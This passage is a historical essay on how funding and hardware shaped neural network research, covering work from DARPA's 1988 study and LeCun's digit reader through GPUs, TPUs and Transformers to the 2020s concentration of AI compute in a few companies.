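| Sun 3 | Workstation | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Warp | Parallel computer | 320,000 | 10 million |
| Connection Machine 2 | Parallel computer | 64 million | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP | Supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |

The Lisp machine had plenty of memory, but the Sun workstation was seven times as fast. The Lisp machine's circuits for checking type tags did not speed up neural network programs, which mostly multiply numbers. Even a personal computer could train a small network overnight, so people without grants could join in. Employees at many companies met at lunchtime to work on neural networks unofficially, and students formed seminar groups, hoping that somebody would later fund their doctorates. Olazaran cites an estimate that the field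 grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

### The DARPA Neural Network Study

Nearly 2,000 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego in the summer of 1987. By then, DARPA was considering its own neural network programme. It asked for position papers, received almost 300, and then commissioned Lincoln Laboratory to assess the field. Bernard Widrow directed the study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. A year or so earlier, Widrow had sat unrecognised at a meeting in Utah while a speaker described his work from 1963, until he raised his hand and introduced himself.

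Many of the panel members were leading advocates of neural networks, but their findings were fairly sober. They learned of 77 applications and examined 11 typical ones closely. Only four were in real use: a program that assessed loan applicants, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words, and the equaliser that corrected signals in modems. The machines most researchers could afford processed at best about 10 million connections a second, a hundredth of the study's estimate for a fly.

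The study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, or about $49 million a year. Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. DARPA approved $33 million. Olazaran says this was for 28 months, while the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported 17, so the annual rate was between about $14 million and $23 million. Jasper Lupo, who had sponsored the study, thought the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA's deputy director of research, Craig Fields, called the programme a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and admitted that the theory was not good enough to support it.

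DARPA's money came after the field's fastest growth, so it can't have started the revival, but it made the subject more respectable. By 1989 most of the large American funding agencies had neural network programmes. Alspector and Dietterich say that DARPA's lasted eight years and that its evaluations in speech recognition, target recognition and sonar showed the "clear superiority" of neural networks. That summary is generous, because other methods soon took over much of the field. Alspector had served on one of the study's panels and designed neural network chips.

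### A van and a digit reader

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon. Its 1,217 inputs came mostly from a video image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser image of distances. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 output units, with about 36,600 connections in total. Forty-five of the output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed whichever had the highest output. The last indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings.

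Collecting photographs of enough different roads would have been difficult, so Dean Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial road images and trained the network on them in 40 passes. On new artificial images, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood in sunny weather, at half a metre a second.

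Another group at the university had written a road-following program by hand, and it drove as well as the network at twice the speed. But that program ran on the Warp, while the network ran on a Sun workstation in the van. They differed more in the work involved, since the network trained in half an hour and the conventional program took many months to design and adjust, although the half hour leaves out the time Pomerleau spent writing the road generator. The network was trained on the Warp. By Lincoln Laboratory's figures, a Sun 3 would have taken 40 times as long, or about 20 hours, which is slow but not prohibitive. A later version learned in under five minutes by watching a person drive (Pomerleau, 1990, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*).

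Some of the money came from Strategic Computing, which had just cancelled its own project to build a large self-driving vehicle. A neural network researcher could use a van, cameras and a parallel computer because a sponsor had bought them for something else.

At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun's group built a network to read handwritten postcodes. They trained it on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, each reduced to 16 by 16 pixels (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*). The US Postal Service supplied the handwritten digits, which came from real mail in Buffalo.

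A network with a separate weight for every connection would have had so many weights that it could have memorised the few training digits and still failed on new ones. LeCun's group reused the same weights across the image, because a feature such as a short vertical stroke is useful wherever it appears. Each unit in the first layer took its input from a patch of five by five points, and a set of 576 units with identical weights covered the whole image. Four such sets had 59,904 connections but only 104 different weights. The complete network had 4,635 units, 98,442 connections and 2,578 adjustable weights. Networks that reuse weights in this way are called convolutional.

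Training took three days on a Sun SPARCstation 1, a newer workstation than the Sun 3. The network misread 3.4% of the test digits, and all the digits it misread were handwritten. When it was allowed to reject the hardest 9% of handwritten digits, its error rate on the rest was 1%. About half of its mistakes occurred because other software had separated the digits badly in an earlier step. The finished network ran on an ordinary signal-processing chip in a PC and read 10 to 12 digits a second. By 1996 NCR was using Bell Laboratories' technology in commercial cheque-reading machines.

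### Speech recognition by counting

In language research, statistical methods replaced hand-written rules well before neural networks did. The most important early work took place at IBM, which had a commercial reason to support it. Smaller computers were taking business from IBM's mainframes in the 1970s, and speech recognition looked likely to need a lot of mainframe time.

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM looked for the sentence *M* that was most probable given the recorded sound *A*. By Bayes' theorem, this is the sentence with the largest value of

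P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying the sentence would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say the sentence. Suppose the end of a recording fits "a bowl of I scream" slightly better than "a bowl of ice cream", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If the second phrase is a thousand times as common, the product of its two probabilities is still more than 800 times as large. The program can calculate this using counts from a large amount of text, without grammar or knowledge of food.

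IBM estimated these probabilities with hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each of which determines how likely different sounds and next states are. Dragon, the Carnegie Mellon program that Harpy's builders borrowed from, also used them. IBM's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that it had typed into computers while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. Very few universities could have afforded the experiment. In the late 1980s IBM also applied statistics to machine translation.

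In the 1970s, each of DARPA's speech teams chose its own grammar. In the second half of the 1980s, the agency adopted shared tests instead. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for training, and the National Bureau of Standards scored all the systems on recordings not used in training. The usual measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

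One of the first shared tasks used questions about naval ships with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system, which used hidden Markov models, recognised 96% of the words correctly when the grammar allowed about 20 words at each point, and 71% without a grammar. Publishing both figures made it much harder for researchers to hide that a good score came from an easy task.

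The rules allowed any method but suited statistical ones. A statistical program needs transcripts, which were free, and it can use another thousand hours of them without anyone reading them, whereas a linguist has to study the new material and write new rules. Jelinek joked that his system got better every time he fired a linguist. The scoring also rewarded small improvements from adjusting probabilities and gave no credit for a correct account of grammar that left the error rate unchanged.

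DARPA's tests favoured statistical methods by counting wrong words, a defensible measure because people who want a transcript care about those errors. IBM had chosen statistics with its own money and without DARPA's tests, so the tests were not the origin of the method's success. By about 1992 statistical methods were mainstream in language research, and hardware had become cheap enough to run them without a mainframe. The tests probably made the change quicker and more complete.

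### Why neural networks lost ground again

In the 1990s statistical methods also overtook neural networks. Alspector and Dietterich say these methods had properties similar to those of neural networks and a better theoretical foundation. The strongest rival was the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1995. Like LeCun, they worked at Bell Laboratories, so a richer sponsor can't explain its success.

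A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. If each example is a list of numbers *x* with a label *y* of 1 or −1, the program looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that satisfy

*y*(*w* · *x* + *b*) ≥ 1

for every example, while making the length of *w* as small as possible. The gap is 2 divided by that length, so the shortest *w* gives the widest gap. This problem has a single best solution, and standard methods find it. Backpropagation may give a different answer for every set of starting weights.

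A straight boundary can't separate the two classes in exclusive-or, but adding the product of the two inputs as a third input makes this possible. The sum *x₁* + *x₂* − 2*x₁x₂* is 1 when exactly one of the original inputs is on and 0 otherwise, so a boundary at 0.5 separates the classes. Support vector machines can use huge numbers of such products without calculating them individually, because they only need a measure of similarity between pairs of examples.

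Support vector machines suited the 1990s because data sets were small enough to keep the number of pairs of examples manageable. The 7,291 handwritten digits form about 27 million pairs, which a workstation could handle, while a million examples would form 500 billion. With little data, a support vector machine was easier to train than a neural network and came with some mathematical guarantees. These guarantees applied only to the measurements that a person had chosen to feed in, and choosing them well still took skill. As in Dotan and Milli's example, the better approach depended on the amount of data.

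LeCun's work allows a rough check on what was holding neural networks back. A slightly earlier version of his digit reader, which also took three days to train in 1989, trains in about 90 seconds on a recent laptop. It still misreads 82 of 2,007 test digits, or about 4%. It misreads 54 when trained on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291, and 32 when trained on the original number with techniques from later decades. (These figures come from similar images because the originals are lost.) A faster machine does not make the old method more accurate, but the later techniques need almost four times as much computing. Each run would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989, and researchers find such techniques by doing many runs.

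Intel and the start-up Adaptive Solutions sold neural network chips in the early 1990s with DARPA's support, but ordinary processors soon overtook them, as they had overtaken Lisp machines. Dan Hammerstrom, who designed the Adaptive Solutions chip, later observed that there was little reason to invent a new design when the next generation of manufacturing would double performance for the same price.

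This decline did much less damage than the one around 1969. Neural network researchers now had their own journals and an annual conference, started in 1987. The standard AI textbook of 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters, whereas earlier textbooks had barely mentioned them. Students continued to learn backpropagation even when few could get a grant to work on it.

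### A small, patient grant

Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in the late 1980s, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The move came with a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. CIFAR is a non-profit funded mostly by governments. From 1998 to 2001 he set up a research unit at University College London, then returned to Toronto.

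In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). The official who recommended it, a physician named Silverman, had noticed that the rest of the group went quiet when Hinton spoke. Most computer scientists at the time would have advised against the programme, so a panel of AI specialists might well have turned it down.

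Hinton directed the programme until 2013. It was far smaller than DARPA's 1988 programme and probably cost less than a million Canadian dollars a year. That was too little to pay for large laboratories but enough to bring together people who already had university posts. In August 2006, for example, the programme held a five-day summer school in Toronto, which opened with Hinton's tutorial on how networks can learn features in successive layers.

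CIFAR has an interest in crediting its own support, and published its account when Hinton won the Nobel Prize. The best argument for the grant's importance is that it lasted nine years, long enough to train several groups of students. DARPA also had no deep learning programme until 2009. But the members had worked on neural networks for years before 2004, and Hinton had continued through moves between three countries, so he would probably have carried on without the grant. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, also developed new kinds of neural network in these years, outside Hinton's circle. The money probably affected where the work was concentrated and how many students joined it more than whether anyone did it.

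## 2006 to 2019: how graphics processors favoured deep learning

CIFAR's grant paid for meetings and students but not for large computers. Hinton and others got their computing power from graphics processors, which were designed for video games rather than neural networks and funded by sales to gamers.

### Why game chips suited neural networks

A computer running a game has to work out the colour of a million or more points on the screen, dozens of times a second. The calculation is much the same for every point and doesn't depend on the result for any other point. A GPU therefore has many small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data, as the Connection Machine's processors did. An ordinary processor uses much of its area for caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and for circuits that control what it does next. Raina, Madhavan and Ng explain in *Large-scale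 Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that a GPU uses less of its area for these, which leaves more room for arithmetic units. The Nvidia GeForce GTX 280 graphics card they used had 240 cores, while the processor in the same desktop computer had two.

Arithmetic units are only useful if numbers reach them fast enough. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and almost as many additions, for a total of about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. The two matrices and the result contain 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, numbers. If the chip moves each number to or from memory once, it does about 2,700 operations per number. For matrices of size *n*, the ratio is 2*n*³ / (3*n*²), or 2*n*/3, so larger matrices keep more units busy.

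Neural networks produce large matrices when they process many examples together. A layer of 4,096 units with 4,096 inputs has about 17 million weights. To process one example, the chip fetches every weight and does two operations with each, or about 34 million in total. To process 4,096 examples together, it fetches the same weights but does 4,096 times as many operations.

Rule matching involves much less arithmetic. An expert system like R1 may use each stored condition only once before it needs another. Each step depends on which rule matched in the previous one, so an order that takes 1,000 steps must still run them one after another, even on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units.

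Some neural networks also run inefficiently on GPUs. Suppose a researcher removes nine out of ten weights from the layer above, cutting the work for the 4,096 examples to 13.7 billion operations. If the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, the GPU has to look up each one's position and fetch inputs from scattered addresses. This slows it down, because a GPU is fastest when neighbouring cores read neighbouring addresses. If its speed falls to a twentieth, the smaller layer takes twice as long as the full one.

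### CUDA and a factor of seventy

Around 2001, graphics chips began to run small programs, called shaders, that calculated the colours of points. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026), some scientists used the chips for simulations and signal analysis but had to encode their data as images. Nvidia's *Corporate Timeline* dates CUDA, the company's system for programming its chips directly, to 2006. Ian Buck of Nvidia told Computer Weekly that CUDA succeeded because it made as few changes as possible to C, a language many programmers already knew.

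Nvidia put CUDA in its gaming cards, although most of their buyers had no use for it. OnMSFT quotes Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, as recalling that this raised costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%. If he meant the cost of making the cards, the cost behind each $100 of sales would have risen from $65 to $97.50, leaving almost no gross profit unless Nvidia raised its prices. Buck said the company made no money from CUDA for ten years.

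Hooker calls the use of GPUs for neural networks a fluke. The similarity between the calculations for games and neural networks was a coincidence, but Nvidia deliberately opened its chips to scientists and spent heavily to do so. It could afford this because millions of people bought its chips for games. The makers of neural network chips in the early 1990s had no comparable market to cover the cost of a new design.

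At Stanford, Raina and colleagues used CUDA to train a kind of network, recently developed by Hinton's group, that learns from unlabelled examples. They estimated that published networks of this kind had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights and wanted to train one with about 100 million. Moving data between main memory and the graphics card was slow, so they kept the weights on the card and sent the examples in large batches. They also tried sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, such as pen strokes, chosen from a set of 1,024.

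| Task | Two-core processor | With GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, 0.6 million weights | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| Fully connected network, 45 million weights | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |
| Network of overlapping image patches, 54 million weights | 18 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes | 10.1 times |
| Sparse coding, about 10% of blocks in use | 14 minutes | 56 seconds | 15.3 times |
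| Sparse coding, about 3% of blocks in use | 3 minutes | 37 seconds | 5.2 times |

The network times are for a million examples and the sparse coding times for 5,000. The GPU helped most with the largest matrices and less with the network of patches, which had more weights but divided them into many small matrices. In sparse coding, using fewer blocks cut the ordinary processor's time by more than three quarters but the GPU's by only a third, because the GPU program updated all 1,024 values at once, including those that stayed at zero.

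Training the 45-million-weight network on 20 million examples would have taken 29 days without the GPU and less than ten hours with it. If ordinary processors had doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have needed about nine years to match this 70-fold speedup. But by 2009, heat and power consumption had begun to limit the speed of a single processor core, so it might have taken longer.

Neural networks had little support at the time, but Raina and colleagues had money from DARPA and from the Office of Naval Research, which had earlier sponsored Rosenblatt. The DARPA money came from a programme on applying what software learns in one task to another, so it helped neural networks indirectly, as the funding for Pomerleau's van had.

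### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, which tested how well programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, now called AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. The team split the network between the cards because neither had enough memory for all of it.

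An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry, which averaged the answers of several such networks, was wrong for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival.

AlexNet processed each photograph 90 times during training, or 108 million photographs counting repeats. Running the network forwards took about 1.4 billion operations per photograph, and backpropagation took roughly twice as many. The total was about 460 million billion operations, or around a trillion a second for five and a half days. In the late 1980s, DARPA's Stephen Squires had hoped to build a supercomputer that fast.

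AlexNet's result does not show how much GPUs alone contributed, because the network also had far more labelled data than LeCun's 1989 network, simpler units that trained faster, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely on memorised details. But more data and newer techniques need more computing, as the rerun of LeCun's digit reader showed, and GPUs made that computing cheap enough for three people at a university.

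Without graphics processors (GPUs), deep learning would probably still have succeeded at companies with big data centres, but later and with fewer university researchers taking part. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that another group did the same task a year later with a small number of GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls the first strategy "scaling out" and the second "scaling up".

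### Google's own chip

Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs suited to them could run almost for free on its many idle computers. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres to run its neural networks for speech. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the company took 15 months to design, build and install a chip for running trained networks. It continued to buy GPUs for training.

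The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers and could do up to 92 trillion operations a second. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip. On average, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of the time.

Performance varied widely around that average. One convolutional network reached 86 trillion operations a second, while two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, reached only 3.7 and 2.8 trillion. To stay fully busy, the chip had to do about 1,350 operations for each byte of weights it fetched. The convolutional network required 2,888 operations per byte because it reused the same weights across an image, while the recurrent networks required only 64 and 96. Compared with an ordinary processor, the TPU ran another convolutional network 71 times as fast and one of the recurrent networks 1.2 times as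 fast.

Recurrent networks made up 29% of the work on Google's TPUs and convolutional networks only 5%, so Google had not simply built the chip around its most common programs. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the faster memory used in GPUs would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed, but the designers had a 15-month deadline and no time to include it. They also lacked time to add support for networks with many zero weights, so the deadline was part of the reason some kinds of network were at a disadvantage.

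### The Transformer

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of a text and updates it after each word. Training on a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in order, since each summary depends on the one before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a group mostly at Google, pointed out that this prevents a computer from processing the parts of one text in parallel. The paper introduced the Transformer, which does not use a running summary.

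For each word, a Transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words to score how relevant each one is, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the average of the values, using those weights. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", a trained network can give "dog" a high weight when it processes "it". If the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, the whole calculation is

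softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *d* is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The calculation consists mostly of two matrix multiplications that cover every word at once.

A Transformer has a million pairs of words to score in a text of 1,000 words, and doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. It does this extra arithmetic to avoid processing the words one after another, which is worthwhile on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units but not on a processor with two. The time saving applies to training, when the whole text is available and the network "can process every element of a sequence simultaneously" (*Data Movement Is All You Need*, 2020). When a Transformer writes new text, it still produces one word at a time.

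The first Transformers set a new record for translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight GPUs. Their designers set out to allow more parallel computing, so this success was hardly luck. Apart from speed, the design has the advantage of linking distant words directly, whereas a recurrent network must carry information through every word in between. Researchers have since developed recurrent networks that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training, and some recent language models combine them with attention. This suggests that slow training was much of what held the older networks back.

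### Capsule networks

In 2017 Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published a design that suited GPUs poorly. It groups units into capsules, each of which outputs a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that some object or part is in the image, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and angle. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule each predict what the whole face would look like. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule, and it repeats this process a few times for every image. The inventors hoped the network would recognise a tilted face without training on many tilted faces.

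*Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut*, a 2019 paper by the Google researchers Barham and Isard, reports that the main capsule operation ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but caused problems on GPUs and TPUs. Speed on those chips depends on a small set of carefully tuned routines called kernels, and none of them matched the many small matrix multiplications that capsules need. Software could generate new kernels automatically, but with mixed results. In a test on an ordinary convolution, the software searched for an hour and the resulting kernel was still eight times too slow. The best solution was to assemble the capsule operation from existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

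Hooker uses capsule networks as an example of an unusual idea that ran slowly on specialised chips, but they probably failed for other reasons. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), tested 121 versions on small images, where speed was less of an obstacle. The connections between capsules hardly changed from one image to another, so the networks were not identifying which parts belonged to which object. The error signals used to train the capsules also faded as they passed back through the layers. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the last of these layers were ever active. Gu, Tresp and Hu, in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), dispute the claim of greater robustness that had attracted people to capsule networks.

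The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the literature classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against about 90% for the leading conventional networks. This gap overstates the difference in merit, because the conventional networks had far more training data and computing. Slow GPU kernels did not cause the faults that capsule networks already showed on small images, but they may have made those faults harder to fix, because each attempted repair took longer to test.

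Pruned networks are better evidence for the hardware lottery. Pruning removes individual weights from a trained network, and researchers agreed that it could shrink networks a great deal with little loss of accuracy. Hooker observed in 2020 that chips and kernels could not use the resulting zeros to run faster, though she expected this to improve. Nvidia's main AI chips since 2020 can skip zeros, but only if two weights in every group of four are zero. Networks with irregularly placed zeros still run slowly, which also makes it more expensive to train sparse networks that people can interpret more easily.

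### Moving software to another chip

A researcher whose idea runs badly on one kind of chip could try another if the software allows it. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker (2023), tested this with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three software libraries that most machine-learning researchers use. For each library, they ran its own tests of about 65 functions, made up of the 20 most used and a random sample of others, on a GPU and a TPU. The last column covers only functions that ran on both chips.

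| Library | Functions that failed some or all tests on the GPU | Functions that failed some or all tests on the TPU | Functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

On the TPU, 81% of the PyTorch functions ran more than ten times slower than on the GPU. A function that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones.

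The slowdowns probably exaggerate what a researcher would experience. The tests were very short, so preparing the program or moving data could take up most of the measured time, whereas a real training run lasts for hours or days. The results for JAX show that the TPU was not the main problem. Google had built JAX with TPUs in mind, and most of its functions ran faster on them. PyTorch added support for the chip later.

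These figures describe PyTorch 1.12 and other software from 2022 and 2023. PyTorch has since gained a compiler that generates many kernels automatically, which addresses part of Barham and Isard's complaint. Buck says that code written for the first version of CUDA still runs on Nvidia's latest chips, so staying with Nvidia has remained easy. Even if a rival chip is equally good, a small research group may not be able to spare the months needed to move its software.

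### Does "The Bitter Lesson" contradict the hardware lottery?

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton explains why researchers keep choosing methods that are later outperformed. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results. This approach works at first, but its progress levels off, and general methods, mainly search and learning, overtake it as computing gets cheaper. Go programmers, for example, spent years encoding human knowledge, until programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves made this work irrelevant. In computer vision, networks that assume little more than convolution replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

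Sutton's examples are all successes for computing power. Two projects from the 1980s are counterexamples. Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation project ran rule-based and logic programs on much faster machines and gained little from them. Sutton could reply that these systems depended on knowledge that people had written by hand. That is fair for expert systems, but the search for logical proofs is also a general method that can use more computing, and it ran into the combinatorial explosion. Sutton's lesson is predictive only if there is a way to identify the right general methods before they succeed.

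Sutton asks which kinds of method win over decades, and Hooker asks why a particular idea wins or waits at a particular time, but they disagree on whether computing can be treated as a single commodity that gets cheaper for everyone. The TPU's speed-ups of 71 and 1.2 times indicate that it cannot. Once single processor cores stopped getting much faster, chip makers added power mainly by designing chips to do more operations at once. This made computing much cheaper for methods that divide into parallel pieces, but did little for general methods that have to work step by step.

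A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose method A's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.1), where *C* is the amount of computing. Method B is better in principle, and its error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.2), but it fits the available chips so badly that it gets only a thousandth of the useful computing. B overtakes A when

(*C* / 1,000)^(−0.2) = *C*^(−0.1)

which gives *C* = 1,000², or a million. If researchers start with *C* = 1 and can afford twice as much computing every two years, this takes about 40 years. B wins in the end, as Sutton would predict, but its supporters may have retired by then. If companies meanwhile design each new chip around A, B's handicap grows and it may never catch up.

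Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by training both methods at several sizes and plotting their errors against the number of operations as well as against time or cost. If B improves faster per operation but loses on time, its disadvantage comes from the chips. If B is worse per operation and the gap widens with size, cheaper computing will not make it competitive on any chip. Running both methods on several kinds of chip is a further check, because a difference in merit should appear on all of them.

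In 2020, Hooker doubted that making networks ever larger would keep improving results, and compared the effort to trying "to build a ladder to the moon". Larger language models have improved enormously since then. This supports Sutton's view in the case of Transformers, but it is little evidence about rival methods, because companies have spent billions of dollars on chips and software for Transformers and nothing comparable on any rival. A fair test would need well-tuned kernels for the rival too, and few engineers can write them.

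## 2012 to 2026: research computing moves into a few companies

In 2012, three people at a university could train the world's best image classifier on two gaming graphics cards. Neural networks kept improving as researchers trained them with more computing power, and companies could afford far more of it than universities could. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traced the resulting shift through 650 notable models. It classed a model as large if it used more computing power in training than three quarters of the models of its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

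The shift has since gone further. In 2025 companies produced 87 of 95 notable models, or 92%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42.

The 2025 count comes from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch includes models for record results, historical importance or frequent citation. Those with the largest machines tend to get the record results, so the list is a better guide to who builds the leading models than to who does AI research. University researchers still write most of the papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other researchers adapt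 to particular tasks. About three quarters of these papers had a senior author at a university, and 22% had one at a company.

### Four GPUs at a time

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions which machines they could use for a single project. In April 2024, the typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. Of those who replied, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so these percentages are rough. But Hao and colleagues found the same median of four GPUs in accepted papers on foundation models.

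Those GPUs have become much better. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that in language-processing papers that gave details of their hardware, including papers from companies, the median set-up was about 14 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2020. Meanwhile, the computing used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). At that rate, it grows about 4,000-fold in five years.

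### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading AI developers at the end of 2025. Its unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Best estimate, in H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
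| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw. Its computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. In 2025, roughly half went to research and training and the rest to serving users. If 2,000 people shared the research and training half equally, each would have the equivalent of more than 400 H100s.

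By then chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were installed and running. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that all five developers together probably had less than half. The more recent estimates in the table add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, or 38% to 51% of those running.

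Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Little of the rest is in universities. The five companies rent much of their compute to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of what they use. Google and Meta also need a great deal of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

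### Which universities lost ground

Some universities gained from deep learning while others fell behind. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock that hit AI conferences but barely affected those on subjects such as software engineering. They used the barely affected conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, and attributed the difference between this estimate and the actual number to deep learning's rise.

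| Group | Effect, in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | −5 |

The negative numbers mean that lower-ranked universities published less than the method predicts, not necessarily less than before. They also don't isolate the effect of GPUs, because deep learning rewarded large private data sets and people who knew how to train networks, and companies were hiring those people. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. They also compared the wording of papers and found that large technology companies worked more on deep learning than either group of universities did. A shortage of either GPUs or staff at universities would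 produce this difference.

Companies collaborated mainly with elite universities. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 papers with published code and found that teams of company and academic researchers chose questions and working practices closer to those of companies. Their papers and code were also more successful than those of other teams. Purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers and worked quite differently. Company money may have changed the academics in the mixed teams, or companies may have picked academics who already shared their interests.

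### Did research topics narrow?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted the AI papers on a large public archive into several hundred topics and measured their diversity in three ways. One of the measures is

Σ *pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*

where *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of research on two topics and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, which is large if they seldom appear in the same paper. The sum covers every pair of different topics, in both orders. A field split evenly between two unrelated topics, with a distance of 1, scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If one topic takes 90% of the research, the score falls to 0.18. If the split is even but the topics are close relatives, with a distance of 0.2, it is only 0.1.

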